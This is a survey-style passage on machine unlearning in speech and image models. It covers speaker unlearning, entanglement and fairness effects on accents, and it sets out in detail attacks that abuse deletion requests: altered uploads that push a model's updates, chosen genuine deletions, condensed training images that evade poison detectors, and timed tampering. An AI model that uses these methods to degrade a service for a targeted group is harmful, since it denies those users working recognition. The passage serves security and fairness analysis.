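Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) treat failure as the goal when unlearning a speaker, arguing in *Go Beyond Your Means* that people may want a recogniser to be unable to transcribe their voice. They unlearned one speaker at a time from Whisper-Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, using a tenth of the other speakers' training data as the retain set. Averaged over five speakers, the word error rate on new recordings of the forgotten person rose from 10.1% to 98.5%, while the rate on the general test set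 rose from 11.1% to 14.0%. Two rival methods made the recogniser fail on the general test set too, with error rates of 85.9% for gradient ascent with a retaining term and 100% for SCRUB. The paper has a different goal for randomly chosen images, where the researchers stopped unlearning once accuracy on the deleted images was close to the original model's test accuracy.

A speech recogniser that fails on someone's voice denies that person service. A customer who asks a dictation company to delete their recordings is probably not asking it to stop understanding them. People with similar voices could lose the service too, although none of these studies measured that. The 2.9-point rise in error on the general test set could mean slightly worse recognition for everyone, or it could mean that about one test voice in thirty became as unintelligible as the forgotten speaker. The first seems likelier,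 since fine-tuning on the same retain set, with no unlearning, raised the test error to 13.7%. Ok and colleagues found no average harm to eight speakers outside the training data, but eight voices are too few to show much about the effect on voices similar to the forgotten speaker's.

Making a model fail on certain speakers does not guarantee their privacy. In the main comparison by Ok and colleagues, a classifier for detecting traces of the five speakers scored 60.1 on the original model, 52.7 on the retrained one and 64.4 on the one altered by gradient ascent. After gradient ascent, the recogniser could no longer transcribe these speakers, but their presence in the training data was easier to detect than before.

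The dispersion method in the last row of the table is their own. It pushes the model's internal representations of each forgotten speaker away from the centre of that speaker's cluster, while ordinary training on the retain set preserves transcription. The classifier's score fell to 52.6, almost the reference value, and the five people could still use the recogniser. So a model can forget a speaker and still transcribe their speech, at least for five people reading aloud in good recording conditions.

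For some products, making the model fail to imitate a chosen speaker is the right goal. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies text-to-speech models that can imitate a voice from a three-second sample. Retraining without a person's recordings doesn't stop such a model from imitating that person, because it can copy voices it was never trained on. Kim, Kim and colleagues therefore train the model to respond to a forgotten speaker's sample with speech in a random voice.

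For keyword spotting and speech recognition, matching the retrained reference model seems clearly better as a goal for unlearning than failing on the deleted speaker, especially when attackers can submit deletion requests. An operator who counts failure on the deleted speaker as success would also count a hostile request that makes the service useless to someone as a success. Measured against the reference model, the same result is an error of nearly 90 points.

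### Why the damage spreads

Unlearning one word or voice harms others because a speech model uses the same weights for many of them. "Stop" begins with the same sounds as "start" and ends like "up", so raising the error on recordings of "stop" also disturbs the weights that detect those sounds elsewhere. Cheng and Amiri add that neighbouring sounds alter one another in speech, so there is no clear boundary between them. Each recording also contains a word and a voice, so unlearning a person's recordings of "stop" can affect both the word and the features the model uses for voices like theirs.

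This mixing is called entanglement, and a first-order approximation shows how it spreads damage. If gradient ascent takes a small step of size $\eta$ (eta), the loss on some other recording $i$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta \ell_i \approx \eta \, \langle g_f, g_i \rangle$$

where $g_f$ is the gradient for the forget set, meaning the direction in which its loss rises fastest as the weights change, and $g_i$ is the gradient for recording $i$. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two directions are similar and zero when they are at right angles. Recordings that depend on the same features tend to have similar gradients, so the model gets worse on them together.

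The entanglement is only partial, however. Ok and colleagues found a trace of the forgotten speakers at the sixth layer, but it faded in the last layers, which specialise in transcription. In *QR-Erase*, restricting the changes to selected layers of Qwen3-Omni lowered accuracy on the forgotten recordings from 52.5% to 15.7%, and accuracy on the retained ones was slightly higher than without the restriction. Information about single recordings was concentrated in fewer layers than information about speaker identity, which suggests that a whole speaker is harder to remove cleanly.

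Cheng and Amiri conclude that speech is significantly harder to unlearn than images or text, but they tested no image or text models alongside their speech models. Later results suggest that weak methods explain a good part of the collapse they saw. Entanglement is still a plausible reason why unlearning damages some abilities more than others. In the question-answering experiment, a plot of a text model's internal representations showed heavy overlap between the private and harmless questions, and answers to the harmless questions were the ones that got worse.

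Before each step, Shamsian and colleagues remove from $g_f$ every component that lies along the gradient of any individual recording in a batch of retained data. With this method, the average test error was 26.9%, with a spread of 0.6 points between speakers. In a simpler version, they removed only the component along the batch's average gradient, and the error was 29.4%, with a spread of 14.1 points.

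An average gradient protects small groups poorly because a rare accent contributes almost nothing to it. A step can leave the average unchanged and still make the regional keyword model much worse for the twelve islanders. Protecting each recording separately helps them only if the method samples retained data that includes their recordings. None of these studies reports results by accent, so operators have no published figure for how much an honest deletion normally harms such a group.

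## Requests that contain altered recordings

An attacker who can upload files can request the removal of altered recordings that the model was never trained on. The attacker designs the alterations so that unlearning does far more harm than it would after an honest request. In one experiment, an image classifier misclassified more than 90% of its training images after a request containing ten altered pictures.

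### An assumption that the methods don't check

An unlearning method takes a trained model and a forget set and returns a new model. Its designers assume that the forget set is part of the training set, but the calculation doesn't require this. Gradient ascent, for example, raises the model's error on any files it is given. If a customer of the kitchen-timer company uploads a recording that the company never trained on, the update still changes the model.

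Retraining isn't vulnerable to altered recordings. A provider that retrains its model starts by deleting the training files that match those in the request. An altered recording matches no training file, so the new model learns from the same data as the old one. The risk comes from approximate methods that compute an update from the submitted files.

Providers that keep no training recordings are especially vulnerable to altered requests. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a cloud company that hosts a model for its developer and handles deletion requests. The company holds a test set but no training data, so users must upload whatever they want the model to forget. This protects users' privacy, but the company has no original recordings to compare with the uploads.

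For targeted degradation, the attacker's problem looks like this:

$$\max_{\tilde D_f} \; E_c\big(U(f, \tilde D_f)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_k\big(U(f, \tilde D_f)\big) - E_k(f) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } k \ne c$$

The attacker submits a set of files $\tilde D_f$, and the provider applies its unlearning method $U$ to the current model $f$. The attacker wants the resulting error on the target category, $E_c$, to be as high as possible without the error on any other category, $E_k$, rising by more than $\varepsilon$, the amount they think the provider will overlook. They may also want the files to sound like ordinary recordings.

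To judge such attacks, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, compare each one with an honest request of the same size.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model uses two numerical features to decide whether someone has said "stop". It multiplies each feature by a weight of 2, adds the results, and answers "stop" if the sum is positive. One group's "stop" shows up only in feature 1, as (1, 0), and another group's only in feature 2, as (0, 1). Both score 2, so the model recognises the word from both groups.

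With the logistic loss, a common training loss for two-class models, one step of gradient ascent at rate 1 changes the weights $w$ to

$$w' = w - \frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{\,y\,(w \cdot x)}}$$

where $x$ is the submitted example, $w \cdot x$ is its score, and $y$ is its label, +1 for "stop" and −1 for anything else.

| Submitted example, labelled +1 | Score before the step | Weights after the step | First group's "stop" | Second group's "stop" |
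|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (0, 1) | 2 | (2, 1.88) | Recognised | Recognised |
| Crafted: (−5, 5) | 0 | (4.5, −0.5) | Recognised | Missed |
| Crafted, scaled to length 1: (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | (2.35, 1.65) | Recognised | Recognised |

The request with unaltered recordings barely changes the second weight, but the one with altered recordings makes it negative. The model now misses "stop" when the second group says it and detects "stop" when they say something else. The first group's score is higher than before.

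The crafted example does this partly because its second feature is five times that of a real recording, and the step grows in proportion. It also sits exactly on the decision boundary, where the model gives the two answers equal probability and the step is about four times as large as for an example that scores 2. The −5 in the first feature pushes the first weight up, which protects the first group.

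If the crafted example is scaled to length 1, it flips neither group in one step. It would flip the second group if the provider took five steps, but the honest example would need ten.

The effect also depends on how the provider combines requests. If it averages the crafted example with nine honest ones, the weights become (2.25, 1.64) and both groups are safe. If it adds up the ten updates, the weights become (4.5, −1.57), which is worse for the second group than the crafted example alone. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) notes that in large systems, too, honest requests mixed with malicious ones can either strengthen or thwart an attack.

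Small alterations can make a model fail if an attacker submits enough altered examples. Huang and colleagues prove this for a linear model whose weights are the sum of its training examples, each multiplied by its label. To unlearn an example, the provider subtracts its term from the sum, which gives the same model as retraining without it. If the attacker shifts every submitted example slightly towards the model's weights, each subtraction also removes a small part of those weights. Enough subtractions make the model misclassify every retained example. With $n$ training examples of length 1 and alterations of length $\varepsilon$, this takes roughly $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ submissions, or about 20 if there are 100 training examples and the alterations are half as long as an example.

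The proof assumes random data with far more features than examples, and Huang and colleagues warn that it doesn't explain what happens in neural networks. But it shows that an unlearning method can work perfectly on every unaltered request and still fail completely on altered ones, so an operator who has tested only unaltered requests doesn't know how the method handles altered ones.

### Ten altered images

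Huang and colleagues attacked two image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. They took between 10 and 100 genuine training images, simulated the unlearning, and calculated which pixel changes would most increase the resulting error on the retained images. They made those changes and repeated the process many times. The final images looked almost the same as the originals.

The simulated provider used gradient ascent with one pass over the forget set, which for sets this small meant a single step, as in the two-feature example. On CIFAR-10, honest requests of the same sizes left accuracy at 98% to 99% on retained images and 87% to 88% on test images.

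The table gives the average drop in accuracy on retained images, in percentage points.

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, full access to the model | ImageNet, full access | CIFAR-10, error queries only | ImageNet, error queries only | CIFAR-10, built on the attacker's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.68 | 31.98 | 38.97 | 69.03 | 48.36 |
| 20 | 93.23 | 79.63 | 27.02 | 59.54 | 29.38 |
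| 50 | 91.92 | 94.79 | 15.59 | 55.80 | 11.63 |
| 100 | 92.39 | 96.68 | 11.89 | 26.43 | 3.63 |

These averages cover five random starting sets. For the full-access and query-only attacks, the experimenters searched for the most damaging settings, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical one. Adding a retaining term made almost no difference. The attacker also did not need to know which of three versions of gradient ascent the provider used. In the worst of the five sets, 20 images built for one version still caused a drop of at least 91 points on the others.

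In the "error queries" columns, the attacker can't see the model's weights, which is why Huang and colleagues call the setting black-box, but does see the unlearned model's error on the provider's retained data after every trial. One run that they timed took 1,000 rounds, each with at least two trial unlearnings. No real provider would process 2,000 trial requests for a customer and report the error on its private data each time. The paper is also inconsistent about this version's results on CIFAR-10. The text gives a drop of up to 89.6 points, but the detailed results for requests built from training images show at most 42.06, so it is safer to rely on the lower figure.

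An outsider would more likely build the request on their own model, as in the last column, and submit it without knowing whether it will work. Huang and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 model for this. The mean drop was 48.36 points for a request of 10 images but only 3.63 for a request of 100. They don't explain the decline. Perhaps a larger set relies on the combined effect of many small alterations, which depends on details of the model they were fitted to. Even these figures probably overstate what an outsider could achieve, because the attacker had the same kind of network and the same training data as the target.

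The decline means that a small request isn't necessarily safe for an operator to carry out. An attacker who can't test on the real model does best with a handful of files, about as many as an ordinary customer would send.

The attacker doesn't need genuine training data either. In an attack that used error queries, ten images that started as random pixels lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 67.14 points. A provider that compares uploads with its stored files would probably notice such images.

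Most of these attacks ruined the whole model, which any test would reveal. Huang and colleagues also tried to make the CIFAR-10 model fail on one class at a time. They report that accuracy dropped significantly on the targeted classes and by less than 10 points on the others. An attacker can therefore target particular classes, but the losses on other classes could still be large enough to notice. If one class in ten lost 80 points and the rest lost 9 each, average accuracy would fall by 16 points, and few providers would release that update.

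### Damage that stays within one class

Hu and colleagues came closer to targeted degradation with less access. They call the effect over-unlearning, where a model loses more than it would have from an unaltered request to unlearn the same data. In their example, a classifier recognises 90% of dogs, and an unaltered request lowers that to 88%. If an altered version of the request lowers it to 80%, the model has over-unlearned.

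Their simpler attack blends each submitted image with one from another class, so that the model also forgets something about that class. It worked poorly. When the request contained 2,000 pictures of airplanes, each blended half and half with a picture of a cat, accuracy on cats fell 8.1 points further than after a request with unaltered pictures. The attack had no effect on two harder image collections.

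Their better attack moves each image to just short of the decision boundary or just past it. The reasoning is the same as in the two-feature example, where the data point on the boundary changed the weights most. The attacker only needs to send images to the model and read the probability it gives each class. This is much less access than Huang and colleagues' attacker needed, although many voice products return only the recognised words, not the probabilities.

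On CIFAR-10, the original model recognised 87.8% of airplanes. After a request to forget 400 unaltered airplane pictures, a tenth of that class's training data, it recognised 81.7%. When the request contained altered versions of the same 400 pictures, it recognised about 29.5%.

Overall accuracy was 79.3% after the unaltered request and 73.5% after the altered one. Airplanes make up a tenth of the test images, so their extra loss of 52 points accounts for 5.2 points of the 5.8-point difference. The other nine classes lost less than a point each on average. When the attacker altered half of the airplane training data, the model recognised only about 2% of airplanes, and the other classes lost roughly six points each.

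The damage is much harder to detect from overall accuracy when there are more categories. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attacker altered half of the training pictures of apples. The model recognised 2 of the 100 test apples, compared with 54 after an honest request. In a version of the attack that didn't steer the errors towards any particular class, overall accuracy was 0.6 points lower than after an honest request.

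The attacker could also partly control which wrong answer the model gives. After Hu and colleagues requested the unlearning of 2,000 airplane pictures altered towards "cat", the model labelled 378 of 1,000 test airplanes as cats, compared with 5 after a request with unaltered pictures. On a voice device, this could be worse than a failed command because the device might carry out a different one.

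These attacks didn't depend on gradient ascent. The provider in the main experiments used a method that overwrites the forgotten images with noise and guarantees that the result approximates retraining. That guarantee evidently doesn't protect the model if the submitted images are false. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* cites work in which poisoned data weakened the guarantees of certified unlearning methods.

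The target models were weak by current standards, with 79.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the results varied with the type of network. On a ResNet, the same attack lowered overall accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points instead of almost 6. The experiments show that damage this narrow is possible, but a modern speech model might not lose 52 points on one keyword.

### Later attacks on other kinds of model

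In federated training, the attacker can be one of the devices that does the unlearning. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of banks that jointly train a credit-rating model. One bank wants another bank's customer to get a bad rating. That bank finds the examples in its own data that most help the model rate the customer correctly, alters them to resemble the customer, and has the system unlearn the alterations.

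When the clients' data was similar, the attack made the model misclassify an average of 91% of its targets on shopping records, 84% on handwritten digits and 93% on CIFAR-10. Genuine unlearning requests caused the model to misclassify at most 7.5%. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues report 80% success when only 0.3% of requests were malicious. All the individual success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each was measured on about 20 targets, so small differences between them mean little.

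When the clients' data differed, the averages fell to 70%, 49% and 84%. Voice assistants resemble this case more closely, because each household's device picks up different voices. The attack also targets single examples that the attacker already knows. The nearest equivalent in speech is a recording of one person saying one phrase, which is much narrower than an accent or a keyword.

Refusing uploads may not be enough to prevent these attacks. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) studies models that learn from networks, such as users and their connections on a social platform. A deletion request there must name an existing account, so made-up data won't work. Instead, the attacker creates altered accounts, waits for the provider to train on them, and then requests their deletion. The attacker never sees the target model or its outputs and plans the attack on a substitute model.

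The altered accounts made up 5% of the network. Deletion using an unlearning method based on estimates of each node's influence lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 24.4% on Pubmed, a network of research papers, and from 73.8% to 20.7% on Citeseer, a similar network. Without an attack, deletion with the same method lowered accuracy by less than two points on either network.

Some of this damage came from fragile unlearning methods rather than the attacker's skill. With gradient ascent on Cora, another network of papers, the crafted nodes caused a drop of 35 points, and randomly generated ones caused a drop of 31. Recordings also lack the links through which damage could spread between accounts. Still, a speech service that lets customers delete recordings from a list is in much the same position as this provider. If an attacker contributed altered recordings earlier, every file in the request matches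 one in the training set, and the service can catch them only by examining recordings when they arrive.

*Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes how confident a model is in its answers without changing the answers. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.100 to 0.338, while deleting random images left the gap at 0.100. The attacker selected unaltered training images, so checking the files wouldn't have helped. Many voice systems use confidence to decide whether to act, ask again or ignore a sound. A system whose confidence is wrong could ignore a person it had understood correctly, and a test that counts only correct words would not detect the problem.

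*The Unseen Threat* (2026) cites other harms from earlier work. In one case, adversarial inputs greatly increased the computation needed for unlearning. In another, a small number of malicious requests made the model easier to fool with altered inputs.

### Would altered recordings work on a speech model?

In some ways speech seems a better target than images, because a recording gives the attacker more values to change without anyone noticing. Most speech models take sound at 16,000 samples per second, so a one-second command has 16,000 adjustable values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. Providers would also use the same gradient-based unlearning methods on speech as on images.

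Ren and colleagues provide some evidence that altered speech can steer unlearning, although they used it as a safeguard. They had no retain set, so they replaced it with copies of the recordings to be forgotten, each changed slightly until the emotion model leaned towards a different emotion. An attacker would want the opposite result but would create the recordings in a similar way.

Entanglement probably also helps an attacker ruin a speech model, because changes to one recording affect many others, but it may make it harder to confine the damage to one group. The two-feature attack harmed only one group because each group depended on its own feature. If both groups had relied on both features, the attacker would have had trouble harming one without harming the other.

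Several steps between the upload and the model could weaken the attack. Apps often compress sound with a lossy codec, which discards detail that listeners barely hear and may remove an inaudible alteration with it. Huang and colleagues used JPEG compression in their image experiments, but only to imitate honest users who had re-saved their pictures, as part of their tests of detection. They didn't check whether the attack survives compression. An attacker who knows the codec could also include it in the simulation.

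Many models also convert sound into a spectrogram, a map of the energy at each pitch over time, and adjust its level before processing it, so an attacker gains little by making a recording louder. This adjustment resembles scaling the crafted example to length 1, which stopped the example from flipping the second group in one step.

Speech recognisers are also harder to attack because they produce a sequence of words instead of one label. Every word contributes to the loss, and the model predicts each one partly from those before it, so the attacker has to control many linked predictions at once. In an earlier study, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues tested a backdoored encoder, and the attack worked almost perfectly for emotion recognition but never for transcription.

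Altered recordings would probably damage a keyword or speaker-identification model if the provider unlearns uploaded files with a gradient-based method. These models give one label per recording, much as the image classifiers give one label per image. It is less clear whether the damage could be limited to one keyword. The image results are weak evidence either way for transcription models.

### The experiment that would settle it

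A keyword model trained on Speech Commands would be a good place to start, because both the model and the dataset are small. The experimenters would first need an unlearning method that keeps the model accurate when requests are honest, because an attack can't noticeably worsen a model that already fails. *Quantum-Inspired Audio Unlearning* (2025) reports that one standard gradient method left accuracy on retained data at 1.07% on Speech Commands with no attacker involved. The paper's own method kept 99.95%, so suitable methods exist.

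For each keyword, the experimenters would then compare an honest request with an altered one of the same size, made from the same recordings. They would measure accuracy on every keyword separately, using new recordings. It would be reasonable to call the attack successful if accuracy on the targeted keyword fell at least 30 points further after the altered request than after the honest one, while accuracy on every other keyword stayed within 2 points of its level after the honest request.

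It makes sense to give the attacker full access to the model at first. If the attack fails even then, there is little reason to worry about attackers without that access. If it succeeds, the experimenters can add the obstacles of a real service one at a time, by having the attacker work from a substitute model, passing the files through a codec, and pooling them with requests from honest users. Operators would also learn which obstacles protect the model.

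For transcription, Shamsian and colleagues already have most of a suitable design. In their speaker tests, they report the word error rate on the forgotten recordings, the retained recordings, the general test set, and new recordings of the forgotten speaker. To test an attack on an accent, experimenters would also need recordings of people with that accent whose voices appear in neither the request nor the training data.

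## Requests for genuine recordings chosen to do damage

A provider can keep altered recordings out of the unlearning step by ignoring uploads and unlearning only its own stored copies. But the requester still decides which copies to withdraw and when. With some unlearning methods, that choice can determine whether the deletion damages the model, and a reviewer who inspects the files will find nothing wrong.

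### Picking the most damaging examples

Huang and colleagues suggest that a provider use an uploaded image only as a search query, then unlearn the closest matches among its stored training images. To see what an attacker could still do, they drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. The model's error on the retained images was 3.8% after unlearning a normal set and 30.9% after unlearning the worst one. The problem was greatest for small sets.

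The 30.9% figure is the worst of 3,000 random draws, so an attacker who searched more cleverly might find a worse set. An honest customer could also submit an equally bad set by chance, about once in 3,000 requests of that size. If speech behaves like these images, a voice service that processes tens of thousands of small unlearning requests a year, one at a time, should expect several such accidents.

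Huang and colleagues repeated the test with exact unlearning, using 500 draws for each set size. The choice of images mattered much less. It mattered slightly more for large sets than for small ones, because removing a large set leaves less data for retraining.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this in simple models. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, show that

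$$\lVert \theta_D - \theta_{D \setminus D_f} \rVert \le \frac{2L}{M} \cdot \frac{|D_f|}{N}$$

The left side is the distance between the weights trained on all the data and the weights retrained without the forget set. $N$ is the number of training examples, $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change, and $M$ is the least curvature the loss can have. Deleting 1% of the data can therefore move the weights by at most $0.02\,L/M$, whichever 1% the attacker picks. The bound holds only for a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. It also limits only the total movement of the weights, so a small group could still lose a lot of accuracy.

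Zhao and colleagues also show that an attacker can do far better than random draws. In their static attack, all the deletion requests arrive at once:

$$\min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_P \in \{0,1\}} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_u(D_f)\big), \qquad D_f = \{x_p : \omega_p = 1\}$$

The attacker can request the deletion of any of $P$ training examples, and the switch $\omega_p$ is 1 if they choose example $x_p$. The weights after unlearning are $\theta_u$, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. With 100 examples there are about $10^{30}$ possible requests, too many to try, so Zhao and colleagues let each switch take any value between 0 and 1, improve all the values together using gradients, and delete the examples whose switches end at 0.5 or more.

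The table shows how often the unlearned model gave one particular wrong answer for a chosen test input. The Diabetes dataset contains health survey responses.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10, random deletions | CIFAR-10, chosen deletions | Diabetes, random | Diabetes, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order (estimates influence from gradients) | 8% | 80% | 4% | 100% |
| Second-order (also uses the curvature of the loss) | 10% | 82% | 6% | 100% |
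| Unrolling SGD (approximately reverses training steps) | 6% | 78% | 4% | 100% |
| Amnesiac (subtracts logged weight changes) | 4% | 74% | 8% | 98% |
| SISA (retrains the affected shards) | 13% | 67% | 47% | 74% |

The SISA row matters most because SISA is exact, so the attack worked there without any flaw in the unlearning. This is consistent with the mild results that Huang and colleagues got from exact unlearning, because they measured error over all retained images, which a few flipped predictions hardly affect.

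The attacker in the table knew the model's architecture and weights. When Zhao and colleagues planned the deletions on one type of image network and applied them to another, the attack still succeeded 68% to 100% of the time. That attack had an easier goal, since any wrong answer counted as a success.

A speech attacker would usually want to harm a group rather than a single recording. Zhao and colleagues took a test image on which the attack had succeeded, gathered the images that the network represented most similarly, and checked whether the same deletions affected those too. With amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 85% of a group of 50. The test favoured the attack because it started from an image on which the attack had already succeeded. Still, speakers who sound alike form the same kind of group, one made up of similar inputs.

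Deletions also did more harm when the training data contained fewer similar examples. This supports the reasoning in the kitchen-timer example, where the model's ability to recognise "stop" after unlearning depended on how many other customers' recordings of the word remained.

### Data made to be withdrawn

An attacker who plans ahead can contribute training examples whose removal will badly damage the model. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed such an attack in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, for a provider that compares each file in a deletion request with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the training data. The attacker asks to delete exactly the files they contributed, so every hash matches.

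The examples come from dataset condensation, which packs information from many images into a few synthetic ones. The method adjusts the synthetic images until their average features match those of real images, as measured by many differently initialised networks. The labels are correct and the images help the model learn, so this isn't poisoning in the usual sense.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker contributed 100 condensed images, or 0.2% of the training data. The model's test accuracy was 89.5% before unlearning. After the provider unlearned the condensed images, accuracy fell to 69.8% with gradient ascent, 67.4% with the first-order method and 57.5% with the second-order method. Unlearning the same number of normal images with those three methods left accuracy above 89%. Amnesiac unlearning of the condensed images reduced accuracy to 10.3%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

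A model trained without the condensed images scored 89.7%, so retraining would not have lowered the score, and the unlearning method caused the entire loss. In the terms used earlier for honest requests, $A_0 - A_R$ was about zero and $A_R - A_U$ was between 20 and 79 points. The provider in these experiments couldn't use other customers' data to repair the model, and a retaining term might have prevented some of the damage.

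The attacker needed the whole training set, perhaps obtained through a colluding developer, to make the best condensed images. An attacker who knew only 2% of it could still lower accuracy to between 75% and 78% with the three methods other than amnesiac unlearning. An attacker with no knowledge of the training data had to condense images from another collection. On some classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, unlearning such images lowered accuracy more than unlearning normal ones did, by 5 to 11 points with those three methods and by 16 to 22 points with amnesiac unlearning.

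Screening at intake may not help much. Five automatic poison detectors flagged none of the condensed CIFAR-10 images, although they caught at least 57.5% of the samples from each of three standard backdoor attacks. A person might do better with speech, because a clip that packs many voices into one second would probably sound odd. But nobody appears to have made condensed recordings for this purpose, so it is unclear whether they would sound odd or whether the attack would work. The image attack also damaged the whole model, so an attacker who wanted to break only one keyword would have to confine the damage.

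### Choosing the moment

The effect of a deletion depends on the state of the model when the provider processes it. Zhao and colleagues treat the attack as a control problem. At each step, the attacker sees the current model and the next incoming request, and must decide whether to interfere before the request passes. The attacker tries to bring the model close to a harmful target model with as few interventions as possible, because constant interference would attract attention.

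Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for these decisions and tested it on sequences of 300 requests. The attacked model moved steadily towards the target, while random tampering had little effect. The policy could also skip many requests and still bring the model almost as close.

This attacker, however, owns no training data. They tamper with other people's requests on the way to the provider, such as by changing a request to delete an example into a request to modify it slightly. At a speech company, this attacker would be a corrupt employee or someone who has broken into the request queue. An ordinary customer who times the deletion of their own recordings can't tamper with other people's requests.

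Such a customer still has some control over timing. They could wait until other people's deletions have left few recordings of a keyword, or spread their own deletions over many months. Suppose the provider accepts any update that lowers accuracy on a keyword by no more than 2 points from the previous version. Twelve monthly updates could lower accuracy from 95% to 71% without failing a check. Nobody seems to have tested either tactic.

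### When half the speakers of an accent withdraw

An attacker doesn't need to choose recordings cleverly if the target group is small. Suppose a recogniser was trained on 100 sentences from each of 1,000 speakers, and 20 of the speakers share an accent. That accent makes up 2% of the recordings. If ten of the 20 withdraw, the provider has to make the model forget 1,000 recordings, which is 1% of the total but half of those in the accent.

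Even perfect retraining would reduce accuracy for this group. As a rough guess, let the error on an accent be proportional to $n^{-0.3}$, where $n$ is the number of recordings with that accent. Halving $n$ then multiplies the error by $2^{0.3}$, about 1.23. If the original model got 88% of this group's words right, the retrained one would get 85.2% right. The true drop could be smaller, because the model also learns from everyone else's speech, or larger if the ten who left had the strongest accents.

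Now suppose that the provider uses an approximate method instead, and the accuracy for this accent falls to 70%. The loss splits into

$$\underbrace{88.0 - 70.0}_{18.0} = \underbrace{(88.0 - 85.2)}_{2.8,\ \text{missing data}} + \underbrace{(85.2 - 70.0)}_{15.2,\ \text{the method}}$$

If the accent also makes up 2% of the test recordings and nobody else is affected, overall accuracy falls by only 0.36 points. Ten speakers leaving at random would usually include nobody with the accent, so ordinary deletions would not have prepared the provider for this result.

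Most of the evidence on such concentrated deletions comes from fairness research, which uses tabular data about people instead of recordings. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, compared retraining, SISA and amnesiac unlearning on small neural networks trained on three such datasets, including one for predicting income and one for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Deletions spread evenly across the data hardly changed fairness. When deletions were uneven, SISA gave fairer results than the other two methods. They cite evidence that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to ask for their data to be removed, which makes uneven deletion the realistic case.

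Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, used a simpler model and deleted records either at random, only from the racial minority in each dataset, or only from the majority. Their main measure averages the gaps between the groups in how often the model correctly predicts "yes" and how often it wrongly does. A second-order method closely matched retraining, but SISA was erratic and sometimes less fair than retraining. They also cite Koch and Soll, who found that SISA disadvantages minority classes.

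The disagreement about SISA is unresolved, but the method could be risky for an accent with few speakers. Suppose the provider assigns each of the 1,000 speakers at random to one of 20 shards. On average, about 7 of the 20 models will have been trained without the accent. After ten of its speakers leave, that rises to about 12, a majority of the votes. Those models may still recognise much of the accent from other people's speech, but they can outvote the models that were trained on it.

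The direction of the effect also varied. Zhao and colleagues randomly deleted records of white defendants, who are the minority in the reoffending data, and the fairness gap widened. But Oesterling and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning methods became fairer on the income data as more minority records were deleted. They suggest that the deleted records may have been outliers.

However, a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. Oesterling and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random treats every group equally. A speech provider that tracks only the gap between accents could therefore miss an update that makes the recogniser worse for everyone, so it also needs to track each group's accuracy.

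They also raise the possibility of a feedback loop, in which worse service prompts more of the group to leave. In the example above, if five of the ten remaining speakers also left, the rough formula would give the retrained model an accuracy of 81.8%. Accuracy on the accent would keep falling even though every update was an exact and lawful response to the requests.

### Harm to groups that no request names

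An attack can harm people whose own data is not deleted. The language-model attack in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* harms performance on a subject that none of its requests mention, and something similar could happen in speech models because groups of speakers share features. If islanders sound much like people on the nearby coast, raising the error on coastal recordings will also tend to raise it on island ones. The attacker then needs to control only coastal accounts, and a reviewer watching for a wave of deletions by islanders will see none.

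Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, measured how unlearning one group affects neighbouring groups in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They had three versions of CLIP sort face photographs into young women, young men, old women and old men, then made the models forget young women. Two of their methods removed that group's text label. Accuracy on young women fell from at least 97% to zero, while accuracy on old women rose by 60 to 71 percentage points.

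Haruna and colleagues call this bias moving from one group to another. The rise, which looks like a benefit to old women, probably happened because CLIP lost the label for young women. CLIP had apparently been labelling many old women as young, and without that label it labelled women of any age as old. In CLIP's internal representation, the label for young women is closer to the one for old women than to the one for young men, so its answers shifted to old women rather than young men. A keyword model that forgets "stop" might likewise output the most similar remaining command.

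Their third method gives clearer evidence of harm. For every image, it removed the feature direction that best separated young women from everyone else. CLIP still recognised 64% to 71% of young women. Its accuracy fell by 28 to 39 points on young men and by 34 to 41 points on old men, although neither group was meant to be forgotten.

These methods edit the classifier and delete no training data, so there is no retrained model to compare them with. They show that an attempt to forget one group can do more damage to others, but not how often real deletion requests would do so.

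### People who leave together

It may seem unfair to call any of this an attack, because legitimate requests can do the same damage. Suppose the ten speakers withdrew because they heard from one another that the company had started selling its recogniser to a border agency. They filed their requests in the same week and asked only for what the law allows. An attacker who controlled the same ten accounts would have submitted the same forget set and, all else being equal, got the same damaged model.

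A statistical test can't distinguish the two cases. If ten of the 1,000 speakers left at random, the chance that all ten came from the group of 20 would be less than one in a billion billion. The departures are therefore almost certainly connected, but relatives, neighbours and members of the same association often leave for connected reasons.

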